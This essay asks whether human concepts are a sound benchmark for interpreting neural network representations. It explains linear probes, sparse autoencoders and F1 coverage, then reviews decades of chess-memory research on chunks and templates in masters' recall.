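# Are human expert concepts the right yardstick for what AI models represent?

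## What it means to score a model's features against human concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and researchers can't simply read them off the weights. Instead, they take a concept that people already have, such as "this statement is true" or "this king is safe", and check whether something inside the network varies with it. A close match usually counts as progress in understanding the network, but how much progress depends on what the match measures. Chess is a convenient example because players have spent centuries naming what happens on the board.

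### One position, three descriptions

The plainest description of the chess position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 is a list of where every piece stands. White has the king on e1, the queen on d1, rooks on a1 and h1, bishops on b5 and c1, knights on b1 and f3, and pawns on a2, b2, c2, d2, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has the king on e8, the queen on d8, rooks on a8 and h8, bishops on c8 and f8, knights on c6 and g8, and pawns on a7, b7, c7, d6, e5, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move. With the castling rights and a couple of move counters added, the description is complete.

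A master would describe the position much more briefly. White's bishop pins the knight on c6, which may not move because the black king stands behind it on the same diagonal. Black is solid but slightly cramped, and White will probably push a pawn to d4. This description skips most of the board, but it identifies the pin, a relation between three pieces and the empty square on d7 that the list does not spell out.

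The third description comes from inside a network. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's input as a stack of 8×8 grids, twelve of which mark the squares of each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. These twelve grids are the piece list in another form. The network then transforms the input in 20 stages, called layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers between 0 and 15. These numbers are the layer's activations for this position, and how they lay out information about the position is the network's representation of it.

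Nobody can see a pin by looking at the 16,384 numbers. Examining them one at a time is of limited help, because a single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated to people. Researchers therefore tend to work with directions, which are weighted sums of many activations.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To compare the master's words with the activations, someone has to turn the words into something a computer can evaluate. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any user-written function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise, so it returns 1 for the position above. Other functions return a graded score, such as how freely the pieces can move. A human concept is a property of this kind that people have named or written as a rule, and a concept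 vocabulary is the whole list of them that researchers check a network against.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "concept" more broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information, even one with no natural human description. A machine concept is a property that a model computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it.

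The standard tool for finding a human concept is the linear probe. Write h for a layer's activations. A probe computes

g(h) = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Researchers label many positions ("knight pinned", "knight not pinned") and let a fitting procedure choose w and b so that g comes out high for the one group and low for the other. They then measure accuracy on positions that played no part in the fitting. With thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can do well for bad reasons, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control: fit the same kind of probe to labels assigned at random, and subtract its accuracy. What remains is the probe's selectivity.

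A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients f. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so only a few directions are active on any one input. Each direction, with its coefficient, is a feature. People name a feature after training, if at all, by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and trying to say what those inputs have in common.

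Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for a structure that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept and affects behaviour. This definition assumes the correspondence that a comparison with human concepts is supposed to test. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders often use the word more loosely, for whatever unit the method returns. How that unit relates to any human concept is unknown until someone measures it.

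### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that researchers run a network on 1,000 positions, 100 of which contain a pinned knight, and that they look at one feature.

| | Knight pinned | Knight not pinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature not active | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the concept, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature is active, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

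Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for the F1 score, because a feature that never became active would still be right on about 900 of 1,000 positions. A feature active on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 score is only 0.18 because it uses the harmonic mean. Coverage is the best F1 score that any feature reaches for each human concept, averaged over a whole catalogue of concepts.

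All of these figures depend on when a feature counts as active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, counts any value above zero as active. A higher threshold can only lower recall and will often raise precision, so the same feature can look broad or narrow depending on the threshold.

A middling F1 score also doesn't show whether a feature is broader or narrower than the concept. For example, if 100 chess positions contain a pinned knight and a feature is active on 97 of them plus 173 other positions, its recall is high (0.97) but its precision is low (0.36), which gives an F1 score of 0.52. Such broad features are common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with the letters of the alphabet. In 55% of cases, the matching feature was active on almost all of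 a letter's examples, but on 2.7 times as many examples in total. These features seemed to detect something like "the letter near the start". A feature like this is an imprecise detector of the letter, but it could still be a precise detector of a property that was not on the list of concepts.

### Three questions behind one number

It is tempting to read a high score as "the network knows about pins". That sentence runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

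In principle, a concept such as "the knight on c6 is pinned" can always be decoded, because it follows from the piece list. No layer can add information that the input lacks, but a layer can put information into a form that a simple readout can recover. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture whose pixels are scrambled reversibly. The scrambled version keeps all the information, but people find the original far easier to understand. Decodability therefore always depends on the type of readout. If a linear probe scores well, a weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover the concept. A low score is much weaker evidence that the concept is missing because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, the information may be there in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly. An F1 score for a single feature is an even stricter test, because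 the network may spread "pinned knight" over five features, none of which scores well alone, while a probe that adds them up does.

**Does the network use it?** A layer can carry information that nothing downstream ever touches, such as leftovers from earlier processing. To find out, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes from the activations the part that lies along the probe's direction,

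h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the network carry on from h′. If its behaviour gets worse, the information probably mattered, provided that the removal did not damage something else as well. If nothing changes, the network may still have a second copy elsewhere.

The information a probe can decode from a model can differ greatly from the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some activations changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

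**How much of what the network represents does the vocabulary account for?** Answering this requires starting from the network, and neither probe accuracy nor F1 measures it directly. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 concepts, each matched perfectly by one feature in a dictionary of 10,000. Coverage is then 1, the highest possible score, but 9,900 features have no description.

Counting features is a crude way to measure the remainder, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. An alternative is to test the whole list of concepts for completeness, which *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines by whether the concepts' values retain enough information to recover the model's outputs. However, a list could be good enough to predict the outputs even if the network computes them another way. Contradictions between the concepts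 on the list can also be a sign that it is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes how these can arise when the human concept set lacks information that helps with a task.

### What humans represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, has drawn what humans represent (H) and what a machine represents (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M∩H, is what both represent, H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only the machine represents. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes the picture from one of Kim's lectures, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-wrote, gives the parts their usual labels.

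Kim's favourite example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled the commentators and helped decide the game. It suggests that AlphaGo computed something the experts watching did not, but because a move is only behaviour, it doesn't show what that was or where in the network it sits.

Every test with a fixed vocabulary begins with a concept from H, so no result can place anything in M−H. A success places the concept in the overlap, while a failure may mean that the concept belongs in H−M or that the probe was too weak. Even a thousand successful probes would enlarge only the known overlap and leave the size of the machine-only region as uncertain as before. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field's many findings of familiar concepts are therefore not an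 unbiased sample of what models represent, since they come from tools built to detect such concepts. Sparse autoencoders avoid this bias at the start, but researchers often reintroduce it by judging the resulting features on whether a person can label them.

None of this shows that M−H is large. Pierucci and colleagues note that a network's possible states can be divided in an astronomical number of ways, but that most of these divisions are noise or arbitrary cuts the network doesn't use. They also expect models trained on human writing to share a great many human categories. AlphaZero is interesting partly because training on human writing can't explain any concepts it shares with people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also distinguishes, within M−H, concepts that people could learn with some effort from any that might resist translation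 altogether.

The circles' sharp edges are misleading because they put each concept either inside the overlap or outside it, whereas an F1 score of 0.67 indicates a partial match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text. They would rather give it its own label, as a reminder that it overlaps with the human concept but probably differs from it in systematic ways.

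### Why researchers use human concepts anyway

One reason to use human concepts is that labels for them already exist. Probes need labels to train on, and handwritten chess engines contain functions that score king safety, mobility or threats in any position. A researcher can use them to label a hundred thousand positions overnight without asking any players. These labels are also fixed before anyone looks at the network, so the comparison can fail. Failure is much less likely when someone names a feature after reading its top examples.

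Taking a large network apart is slow, and McGrath and colleagues argue that deeper study would be unlikely to yield much if the network's activations bore no relation to anything people recognise. This is a further reason to check for familiar concepts first.

The most important reason to score features against human concepts is that people have to be able to understand the explanation. An exact description of a layer as 16,384 numbers would be correct but useless to a player, a doctor or a safety team. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) makes alignment with the listener's vocabulary a requirement for interpretability. A machine concept should mean the same thing as the human concept whose name it shares, so that a person who knows how the human concept has changed can predict how the machine's will change. The match need not be perfect, since slight differences in meaning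 rarely disrupt communication. For some purposes, the model need not even use the concept. Barez and colleagues, for example, accept probes as alarms for deceptive behaviour, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time.

These reasons justify starting from human words, but they do not settle whether the words capture what experts see, and Kim's picture leaves that open. Schut and colleagues describe H as what humans know. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) introduced the circles as vocabularies and the concepts that one can describe with them. The two versions of H are the same only if people have words for everything they represent, and they do not. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can tell the colours apart even though English has only one. Hewitt and colleagues note that chess players developed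 words like "fork" and "pin" through shared games and many rounds of discussion. A vocabulary developed for conversation may leave out much of what a master sees at a glance. Memory experiments suggest that it does, since masters seem to store positions as chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as single units and rarely put into words.

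## How timing experiments found chunks in chess masters' memory

The timing experiments built on an effect that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot discovered in the 1940s while studying how chess players choose a move. Masters and weaker players considered similar numbers of moves and looked about equally far ahead, but they differed far more on a memory test. De Groot showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, removed it, and asked the player to set it up again on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after a view of 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest participant, a strong amateur, placed only about half correctly.

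Getting half the pieces right is a modest result, because pieces tend to stand in typical places. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) cites a later finding by de Groot that a player can get more than 44% right by setting up an average position from master games.

When researchers put the same pieces on random squares, most of the masters' advantage disappeared, so it must depend on how pieces stand in real games, not just on better memory in general. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items for a few seconds. Chase and Simon proposed that masters can hold no more items than anyone else, but that each item can be a whole chunk instead of a single piece. A master with room for five chunks of four or five pieces each could rebuild a board of more than 20 pieces.

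### The copying task and the recall task

De Groot's results made chunks plausible but gave no way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins. Chase and Simon looked for these boundaries by filming three people as they put pieces on a board. The three were a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur, two rating bands below master) and a beginner. Gobet and Simon's later paper, *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), lists them as a master, an expert and a Class A player, but the original paper explicitly describes the third person as a beginner.

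In the copying task, the player looked at a position on a board to their left and rebuilt it on an empty board as quickly as possible, glancing back as often as necessary. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so pieces placed without looking back would belong to the same chunk, and a new glance would mark the start of another. Pieces placed within one glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. When the player looked back between pieces, the average interval was 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the Class A player and 3.5 for the beginner.

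The recall task resembled de Groot's. The player saw a position for five seconds, rebuilt it from memory, and got further five-second views if the first attempt was not perfect. On middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after the first view, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones.

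De Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, so 16 was a weak result for a master. Some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not getting the "sense" of them. Chase and Simon therefore added nine positions in which no exchange was under way. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. Knowing the particular game hardly helped the master, who recognised four of the nine positions within a second but scored 83% on these, against 79% on the other five.

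### Why a two-second pause counts as a boundary

The recall task has no glances to mark the boundaries between chunks, so Chase and Simon used the two-second limit from the copying task. They counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk and treated a longer pause as a break between chunks.

To test this rule, they recorded five relations between each piece and the one placed just before it:

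- **attack:** one of the two attacks the other;
- **defence:** one of the two defends the other;
- **proximity:** they stand on adjacent squares;
- **colour:** both are white or both are black;
- **kind:** both are pawns, both are rooks, and so on.

If long pauses separate chunks, pieces placed just before and after a long pause should be related about as often as two pieces picked at random, while pieces placed in quick succession should be related much more often. Chase and Simon calculated the chance rates by counting the relations between all possible pairs of pieces in their positions. The table shows four of the 16 combinations, as shares of all successive placements in positions from real games.

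| Relations between the two pieces | Copying, same glance | Recall, under 2 s | Copying, new glance | Recall, over 2 s | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Proximity, colour, kind (mostly pawns side by side) | 16% | 22% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Defence, proximity, colour, kind (mostly pawn chains) | 23% | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Defence, proximity, colour | 15% | 20% | 11% | 19% | 5% |

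Pawns side by side make up 1% of all pairs, but 22% of the pairs placed in quick succession during recall and 1% of those separated by a long pause. Across all 16 combinations, the rates for quick successions in recall correlated at 0.89 with those for a single glance in copying, and had practically no correlation with the rates expected by chance. The rates after long pauses correlated at 0.91 with those after a new glance and at 0.87 with chance rates. Setting the boundary between quick successions and long pauses at two and a half seconds would have given essentially the same results.

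The last row is an exception. After a long pause, players often placed a piece next to the previous one, with one of the two defending the other, presumably because they used the pieces already on the board to find the next chunk. A two-second pause therefore doesn't mean that two pieces are unrelated.

Some of the very short intervals also occurred simply because players picked up two or more pawns or rooks at once and put them down in quick succession. Chase and Simon mention in a footnote that the results did not change when they repeated the experiment with players naming the pieces aloud or writing them on a diagram.

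### Chunk sizes in 1973

When the players recalled middlegame positions, chunk size rose only slightly with skill. The master's chunks averaged 2.5 pieces, the Class A player's 2.1 and the beginner's 1.9. The differences were larger for the first chunk each player put down, which averaged 3.8, 2.6 and 2.4 pieces respectively. In the copying task, chunk size didn't rise with skill, and the averages were 2.0, 2.8 and 2.0 pieces.

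The relations that held chunks together hardly varied with skill either. In the recall task, the master's rates for the 16 combinations correlated at 0.95 with the beginner's, though the master linked more pieces at a time.

The number of chunks each player recalled was a problem for the theory. If short-term memory has the same capacity in everyone, all three players should have recalled about the same number, but the master averaged 7.7 chunks per middlegame position, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or might guess well enough that some correct guesses were counted as recall, but with only one master they could not tell which.

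### From a simulation to 50,000 chunks

The usual figure for the number of chunks in a master's long-term memory is an estimate, since nobody has counted them. It comes from MAPP, a program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973 to imitate players in the recall task. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *MAPP* page, the program scans the board and stops at pieces that stand out. If the pieces around one of these form a pattern it has already stored, it puts a label for that pattern into a short-term memory that holds about seven labels. After the board is removed, it looks up each label in its long-term store and puts the corresponding pieces back on their squares.

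MAPP recalled more than Class A players but less than masters, and it tended to put back the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin then estimated that the program would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match a grandmaster. Other researchers often give the figure as 50,000, roughly the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

The range is so wide partly because recall improves slowly as the store grows. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, ran a related program with up to 70,000 stored patterns and found that its recall closely followed

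R = a + b log N,

where R is the percentage of pieces recalled, N is the number of patterns, and a and b are constants. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in N adds the same number of percentage points. Anyone who reads the curve backwards, from a master's recall to the size of the store, will therefore turn a small error in R into a large error in N.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that 50,000 was far too many and that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He argued that a chunk might record only how pieces relate to each other, not which squares they are on. A king behind three pawns would then be the same chunk on either side of the board and for either colour, so players would need far fewer chunks. Experiments with mirrored and rearranged positions count against this, because players recalled them less well than the originals even where the relations between the pieces were unchanged.

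*Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998), a reply to Holding, concludes that the original estimate of 50,000 chunks is not inflated. The experiments undermine Holding's reason for lowering the estimate, but they don't independently confirm it, because it still depends on a program that stores and retrieves patterns the way its designers assumed people do. Gobet and Simon accept two of Holding's other criticisms, that the 1973 theory made chunks too small and that it underestimated how quickly masters can store a position in long-term memory.

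### Repeating the experiments on a computer

The study had only three participants, and the one master among them was out of practice, so it is weak evidence for a general theory. Players can also hold only so many pieces in one hand, so a large chunk might have looked like several small ones when a player had to reach for more pieces.

Gobet and Simon's 1998 paper *Expert Chess Memory* addressed both problems. They tested 26 players (five masters, nine experts and 12 Class A players) on a computer, where the players had to select each piece separately with the mouse. Because this is slower than reaching for a piece, Gobet and Simon subtracted the time spent moving the mouse to the destination square. After this correction, 79.5% of the intervals within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.1% of those that included a new glance. The two-second boundary therefore held with a different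 apparatus and a much larger group.

Masters recalled 92% of the pieces in game positions, experts 57% and Class A players 32%. The chunks were much larger than in 1973. Gobet and Simon took each player's largest chunk in each position and found the median across positions. In recall, the masters' medians averaged 16.8 pieces, whereas the master of 1973 had a median of five. In a few cases, a player put back every piece in one uninterrupted run. Masters and Class A players differed by less than one chunk in the number they recalled, which is much closer to the theory's prediction. Gobet and Simon interpret the largest chunks as templates, which are chunks with slots for the details of a position.

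They also checked whether chunks might be a by-product of players slowing down as they run out of things to remember. They ignored the pauses and assigned two successive pieces to the same chunk if they shared at least two of the five relations. Over about 30 placements, the intervals within these chunks grew by about half, while those between chunks doubled. Fatigue or fading memory alone would not obviously produce two different rates of slowing. In the recall of game positions, the definitions based on pauses and on relations agreed on 74% of placements. This is good evidence that both capture something real, although they disagree on about a quarter of the individual boundaries.

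Three of the five relations accounted for most of the differences in timing. For pieces within a chunk, the best-fitting equation was

interval in seconds = 1.754 − 0.266 (same kind) − 0.287 (same colour) − 0.180 (proximity),

where each term in brackets is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. A white pawn next to another white pawn would thus follow it after about 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.75 for a piece that shared none of the three. Attack and defence, the most chess-like relations on the list, added nothing significant. Gobet and Simon point out that both are rarer than the other three, and that colour, kind and proximity also matter to the meaning of a position.

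### Two boards, the same players

The larger chunks might have come from stronger players or from the computer. To separate the two explanations, Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, gave both versions of the tasks to the same four masters, four Class B players and four novices. The masters recalled 70% of the pieces in game positions, the Class B players 45% and the novices 17%. The type of board made no difference to these scores but a large difference to the chunks.

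| Masters, recall of game positions | Board | Pieces recalled | Largest chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon (1 master) | Physical | 62–81% | 5 |
| Gobet and Simon (5 masters) | Computer | 92% | 16.8 |
| Gobet and Clarkson (4 masters) | Physical | 70% | 7.5 |
| Gobet and Clarkson (4 masters) | Computer | 70% | 14.8 |

The masters also produced fewer chunks on the computer, averaging under three per position compared with 4.5 on the physical board. Since they remembered just as much on both boards, Gobet and Clarkson conclude that the limit on how many pieces a hand can hold had split large chunks into smaller ones on the physical board. This inference is reasonable, but the boards also differed in other ways, and nobody varied only the number of pieces a player could hold.

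The computer might instead have made chunks look too large. In the copying task, players sometimes studied the screen for as long as 45 seconds before placing anything, which is long enough to learn new groups. Gobet and Clarkson found that chunk size rose with viewing time when players looked for more than three seconds, with a correlation of 0.71 for the masters, but not when they looked for less. Even in these shorter looks, 67% of the masters' chunks had at least four pieces, compared with 12% of the novices'. Copying therefore exaggerates chunk size somewhat, while recall after five seconds leaves much less time for learning. Gobet and Clarkson also acknowledge that players might join small chunks as they place the pieces.

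The average of "2.5 pieces per chunk" therefore depends on both the master and the apparatus. The conclusion that stronger players use larger chunks is better supported, because it held on both types of board.

These studies also corrected the early result on random positions. In Gobet and Simon's experiment, masters recalled 19% of the pieces and Class A players 12%. In Gobet and Clarkson's, masters recalled 22% and novices 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but other studies consistently show a small advantage for stronger players. Chunking theory can explain this advantage, because even a random position will contain a few small patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. In the 1996 simulation, recall of random positions rose slightly, to a maximum of 23%, as the store grew.

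### Finding units without asking for their names

Timing divides a player's work into consecutive stretches, so each piece ends up in exactly one chunk, but chunks in memory may overlap or contain smaller chunks. When the psychologist Michelene Chi asked players in 1978 to draw lines around the groups they saw, some of the groups overlapped. Other researchers have had players combine their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones. Gobet and Simon grant that this is a serious problem for dividing a position into precise chunks, but they consider it much less serious for comparing the relations between pieces on either side of short and long pauses.

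The groups that players drew give mixed support to the chunks found by timing. Chi's players took about 3 seconds to place a piece from a new group and about 1.5 seconds within a group, which fits the two-second boundary well. Gobet and Clarkson ran the same check and found a poor match. In game positions, their players' drawn groups averaged 3.9 pieces, compared with 9.8 for the chunks found by timing. About 79% of the drawn groups fitted into a chunk, allowing a difference of one piece, but only 35% of the chunks fitted into a drawn group. The players had 28 positions to mark at the end of a long session, and they understood the task in different ways. One novice twice drew a ring around all the white pieces and another around all the black ones. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the chunks, but it shows that asking people to point out meaningful groups can produce different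 units than watching them work does.

Errors also helped locate the chunks. Chase and Simon noticed that players first placed the pieces they remembered, then tried to work out where the rest belonged. They assumed guessing had begun when a player paused for at least ten seconds and then made mostly errors, or made errors along with a series of pauses of at least five seconds. They left those placements out when counting chunks. In 1992, Andreas Gold and Klaus Opwis grouped pieces that players tended to get right or wrong together, without using timing. Their groups were much like those found from pauses, and included castled kings, pawn chains and familiar arrangements on the back rank.

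None of these methods required a master to name a chunk. Chase and Simon thought that a player takes in the board too quickly to describe the process accurately, and that the process is "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". They named the chunks themselves, after using the pauses to identify them. Of the master's 77 chunks in 14 positions, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of the same colour, and 17 fitted none of these familiar types.

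Their list of five relations had a gap too. The counts suggested that players noticed attacks only between neighbouring pieces, but the master's placements seemed to show something more. Chase and Simon therefore picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the 14 positions, most of them against a king. In 11 of these, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces into the same chunk, usually without the pieces under attack. A rook and a knight attacking the same king need not defend each other or stand side by side, so they might share only their colour among the listed relations. The short pause between placing them showed that they belonged together.

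## Templates, and what chess masters can put into words

Chunking theory implies that a master should easily forget a position. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a five-second view should leave nothing new in long-term memory, and any task that fills short-term memory afterwards should push the position out. In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them other work in the meantime. According to Gobet, recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall.

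### Recalling several boards in a row

*Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) put much more strain on short-term memory. Players from Class A to grandmaster saw up to five positions for five seconds each, then tried to rebuild them all. They recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces with more boards, but strong players still recalled more pieces than the original theory allowed. Longer pauses between boards improved recall. In a third experiment, one master practised until able to recall nine boards, with an average accuracy above 70% and as many as 160 pieces on the right squares.

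A short-term memory that holds seven chunks of at most six pieces could hold only 42 pieces. The nine-board result isn't typical of ordinary chess memory because, as Gobet explains, the master saw each board for eight seconds and had trained to link boards with the names of famous players. But players without this training could usually recall four or five boards at about 60% accuracy. With about 25 pieces on each board, that is 60 to 75 pieces, still more than 42.

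The theory could still hold if chunks were larger. By the two-second rule, the masters in these experiments had chunks of up to 15 pieces, and a player who kept the largest chunk from each board could recall several boards without exceeding the limits of memory. But an exact arrangement of 15 pieces hardly ever recurs, so a master would have to memorize an enormous number of them to match most positions. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that the largest units are partly blank.

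### A template from the King's Indian Defence

A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary from game to game. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, by Gobet and Simon, shows one that CHREST, their simulation of chess memory, acquired from studying positions. Its pieces are placed as they often are in the King's Indian Defence, an opening in which Black puts a bishop on g7 and lets White occupy the centre with pawns.

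| Part of the template | Contents |
|---|---|
| Core, White | pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2; bishop on e3; knight on c3 |
| Core, Black | pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6; knight on c5; bishop on g7 |
| Slots filled for this position | white king on g1, white rook on e1, white bishop on f1, black knight on d7, black pawn on b7 |
| Slots still empty | several squares, including d4 and e5; a white knight; a black bishop |

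The core supplies 13 pieces and the filled slots another five, so a player could put back 18 pieces while holding a single item in short-term memory.

CHREST looks at about 20 squares during a five-second view, roughly the number of times a person's eyes come to rest in that time. It sorts the pieces around each square through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on what stands where. Each branch ends at a stored pattern. When several branches below one pattern test the same square or the same kind of piece, the program creates a slot for that square or kind of piece. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, but building the template takes a long time, perhaps hours. Gobet and Simon expect Class A players to have few templates and masters to have several thousand.

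In the theory, a template also links to the name of the opening and to suitable plans and moves. For the structure above, White might plan to put pressure on the black pawn on d6. Studies of blindfold chess, which people play without seeing the board, contain verbal examples of such links. One example that Gobet cites sums up the Panov Attack, another opening, as an attack by White on the king's side that Black answers in the centre. The links also work in reverse, so a player can reach a template from the name of an opening or of a master who often plays it.

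To test CHREST, Gobet and Simon showed positions to 20 players for between 1 and 60 seconds. Masters recalled about as much after one second as experts did after ten, and they came close to their maximum recall after about three. The simulation matched the human results well, using learning times that earlier work on other kinds of memory had already fixed. This is good evidence for the theory's account of how masters store pieces, but it doesn't test the links to plans. *A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) describes the first version of the program, which did not yet have the part of long-term memory that would hold plans and openings. That version also recalled nearly eight pieces from random positions, while people recall about four.

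### Chunks that belong to particular squares

Holding thought that masters need far fewer than 50,000 chunks, because a chunk could in principle record just the pieces' positions relative to one another. Gobet and Simon tested this idea by showing 25 players mirror images of game positions. One reflection exchanged the two sides, so that a white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 became a black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Another exchanged left and right, which moved the white king to b1, and a third did both. The reflections preserved all the attacks and defences and, with rare exceptions, the value of the position. When questioned afterwards, none of the players seemed to have recognised the reflections.

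| Pieces recalled after five seconds | Masters | Experts | Class A players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions, or only the sides exchanged | 77.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% |
| Left and right exchanged, with or without the sides | 62.9% | 38.6% | 27.5% |

The average loss from swapping left and right was 10.3 percentage points. A simplified version of CHREST, in which every chunk included the exact squares, lost 11.4. Castled kings contribute to this loss because players usually castle on the king's side, so the reflection produces arrangements that rarely occur in real games.

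Swapping only the two sides did not reliably change the players' recall. This doesn't settle whether masters store the white and black versions of a pattern separately, because the simulation did so and lost only about two points. The reflections also reversed the direction of the relations between pieces, so location alone may not explain the loss. Masters still recalled about four-fifths as much as before. Gobet and Simon allow that players may store some relations between pieces without their squares, as well as chunks that include the squares.

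The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma cut chess positions into quarters and swapped two of them, which moved the pieces without reversing them. Players recalled the pieces in the swapped quarters even worse than those in random positions. But the swap put white pieces where black ones normally stand, so players may have ignored those quarters because they looked wrong. Saariluoma therefore built hybrid positions by taking each quarter from a different game and keeping it in its original corner. Players recalled the hybrids about as well as real positions, although no single opening or plan fitted the whole board.

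The good recall of hybrids is the strongest evidence here that chunks include the squares pieces stand on. It is also awkward for templates, because it means players can remember most of a position without recognising its type. Mirroring positions had no reliable effect on recall in the first version of CHREST, which could note single pieces on an internal board. When Gobet made the program rebuild positions without those notes, mirroring affected its recall, as it does for people.

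### What masters mention and what they leave out

De Groot and Gobet studied what players said about positions they had looked at. According to Gobet and Simon's summary of these reports, masters often named the type of opening or the main strategic plans, but almost never mentioned clusters of pieces linked by defence, attack and proximity. About once per report, they described a visual image, such as a contrast of colours or a geometrical shape.

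The same preference appeared in a guessing game that the psychologist Hans Gruber ran in 1991. Players could ask questions about a position they had not yet seen. Novices asked where individual pieces stood, while experts asked about how the game had gone, where it was heading, and the plans and evaluations.

De Groot and Gobet suggest that the clusters may be missing because the units are so self-evident that masters are not conscious of them, or because masters have no verbal labels for many of them. Someone compiling a list of chess concepts could add a unit that is merely too obvious to mention by asking masters about it directly, but would first need a new word for a unit without a label.

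We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right, and each is probably right about some chunks. Players have terms for pawn chains and castled kings, which made up a good part of what Chase and Simon found in their master's memory, so at least those chunks are ones that people could name but didn't mention. But each term covers many arrangements. A castled king with a knight on f3 and the same king without the knight can be two different chunks in CHREST, and players have no separate names for them.

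It is plausible that masters are not conscious of many units, because they take in positions so quickly. Gobet describes an experiment in which strong players saw eight white pieces on a miniature board for 150 milliseconds and recalled 6.7 of them on average, compared with 4.5 for weak players. Nobody can describe a position in words in that time. In another experiment, players did a second task while they looked at a position. A verbal task hardly affected their recall, but a visual and spatial one cut it by more than two-thirds.

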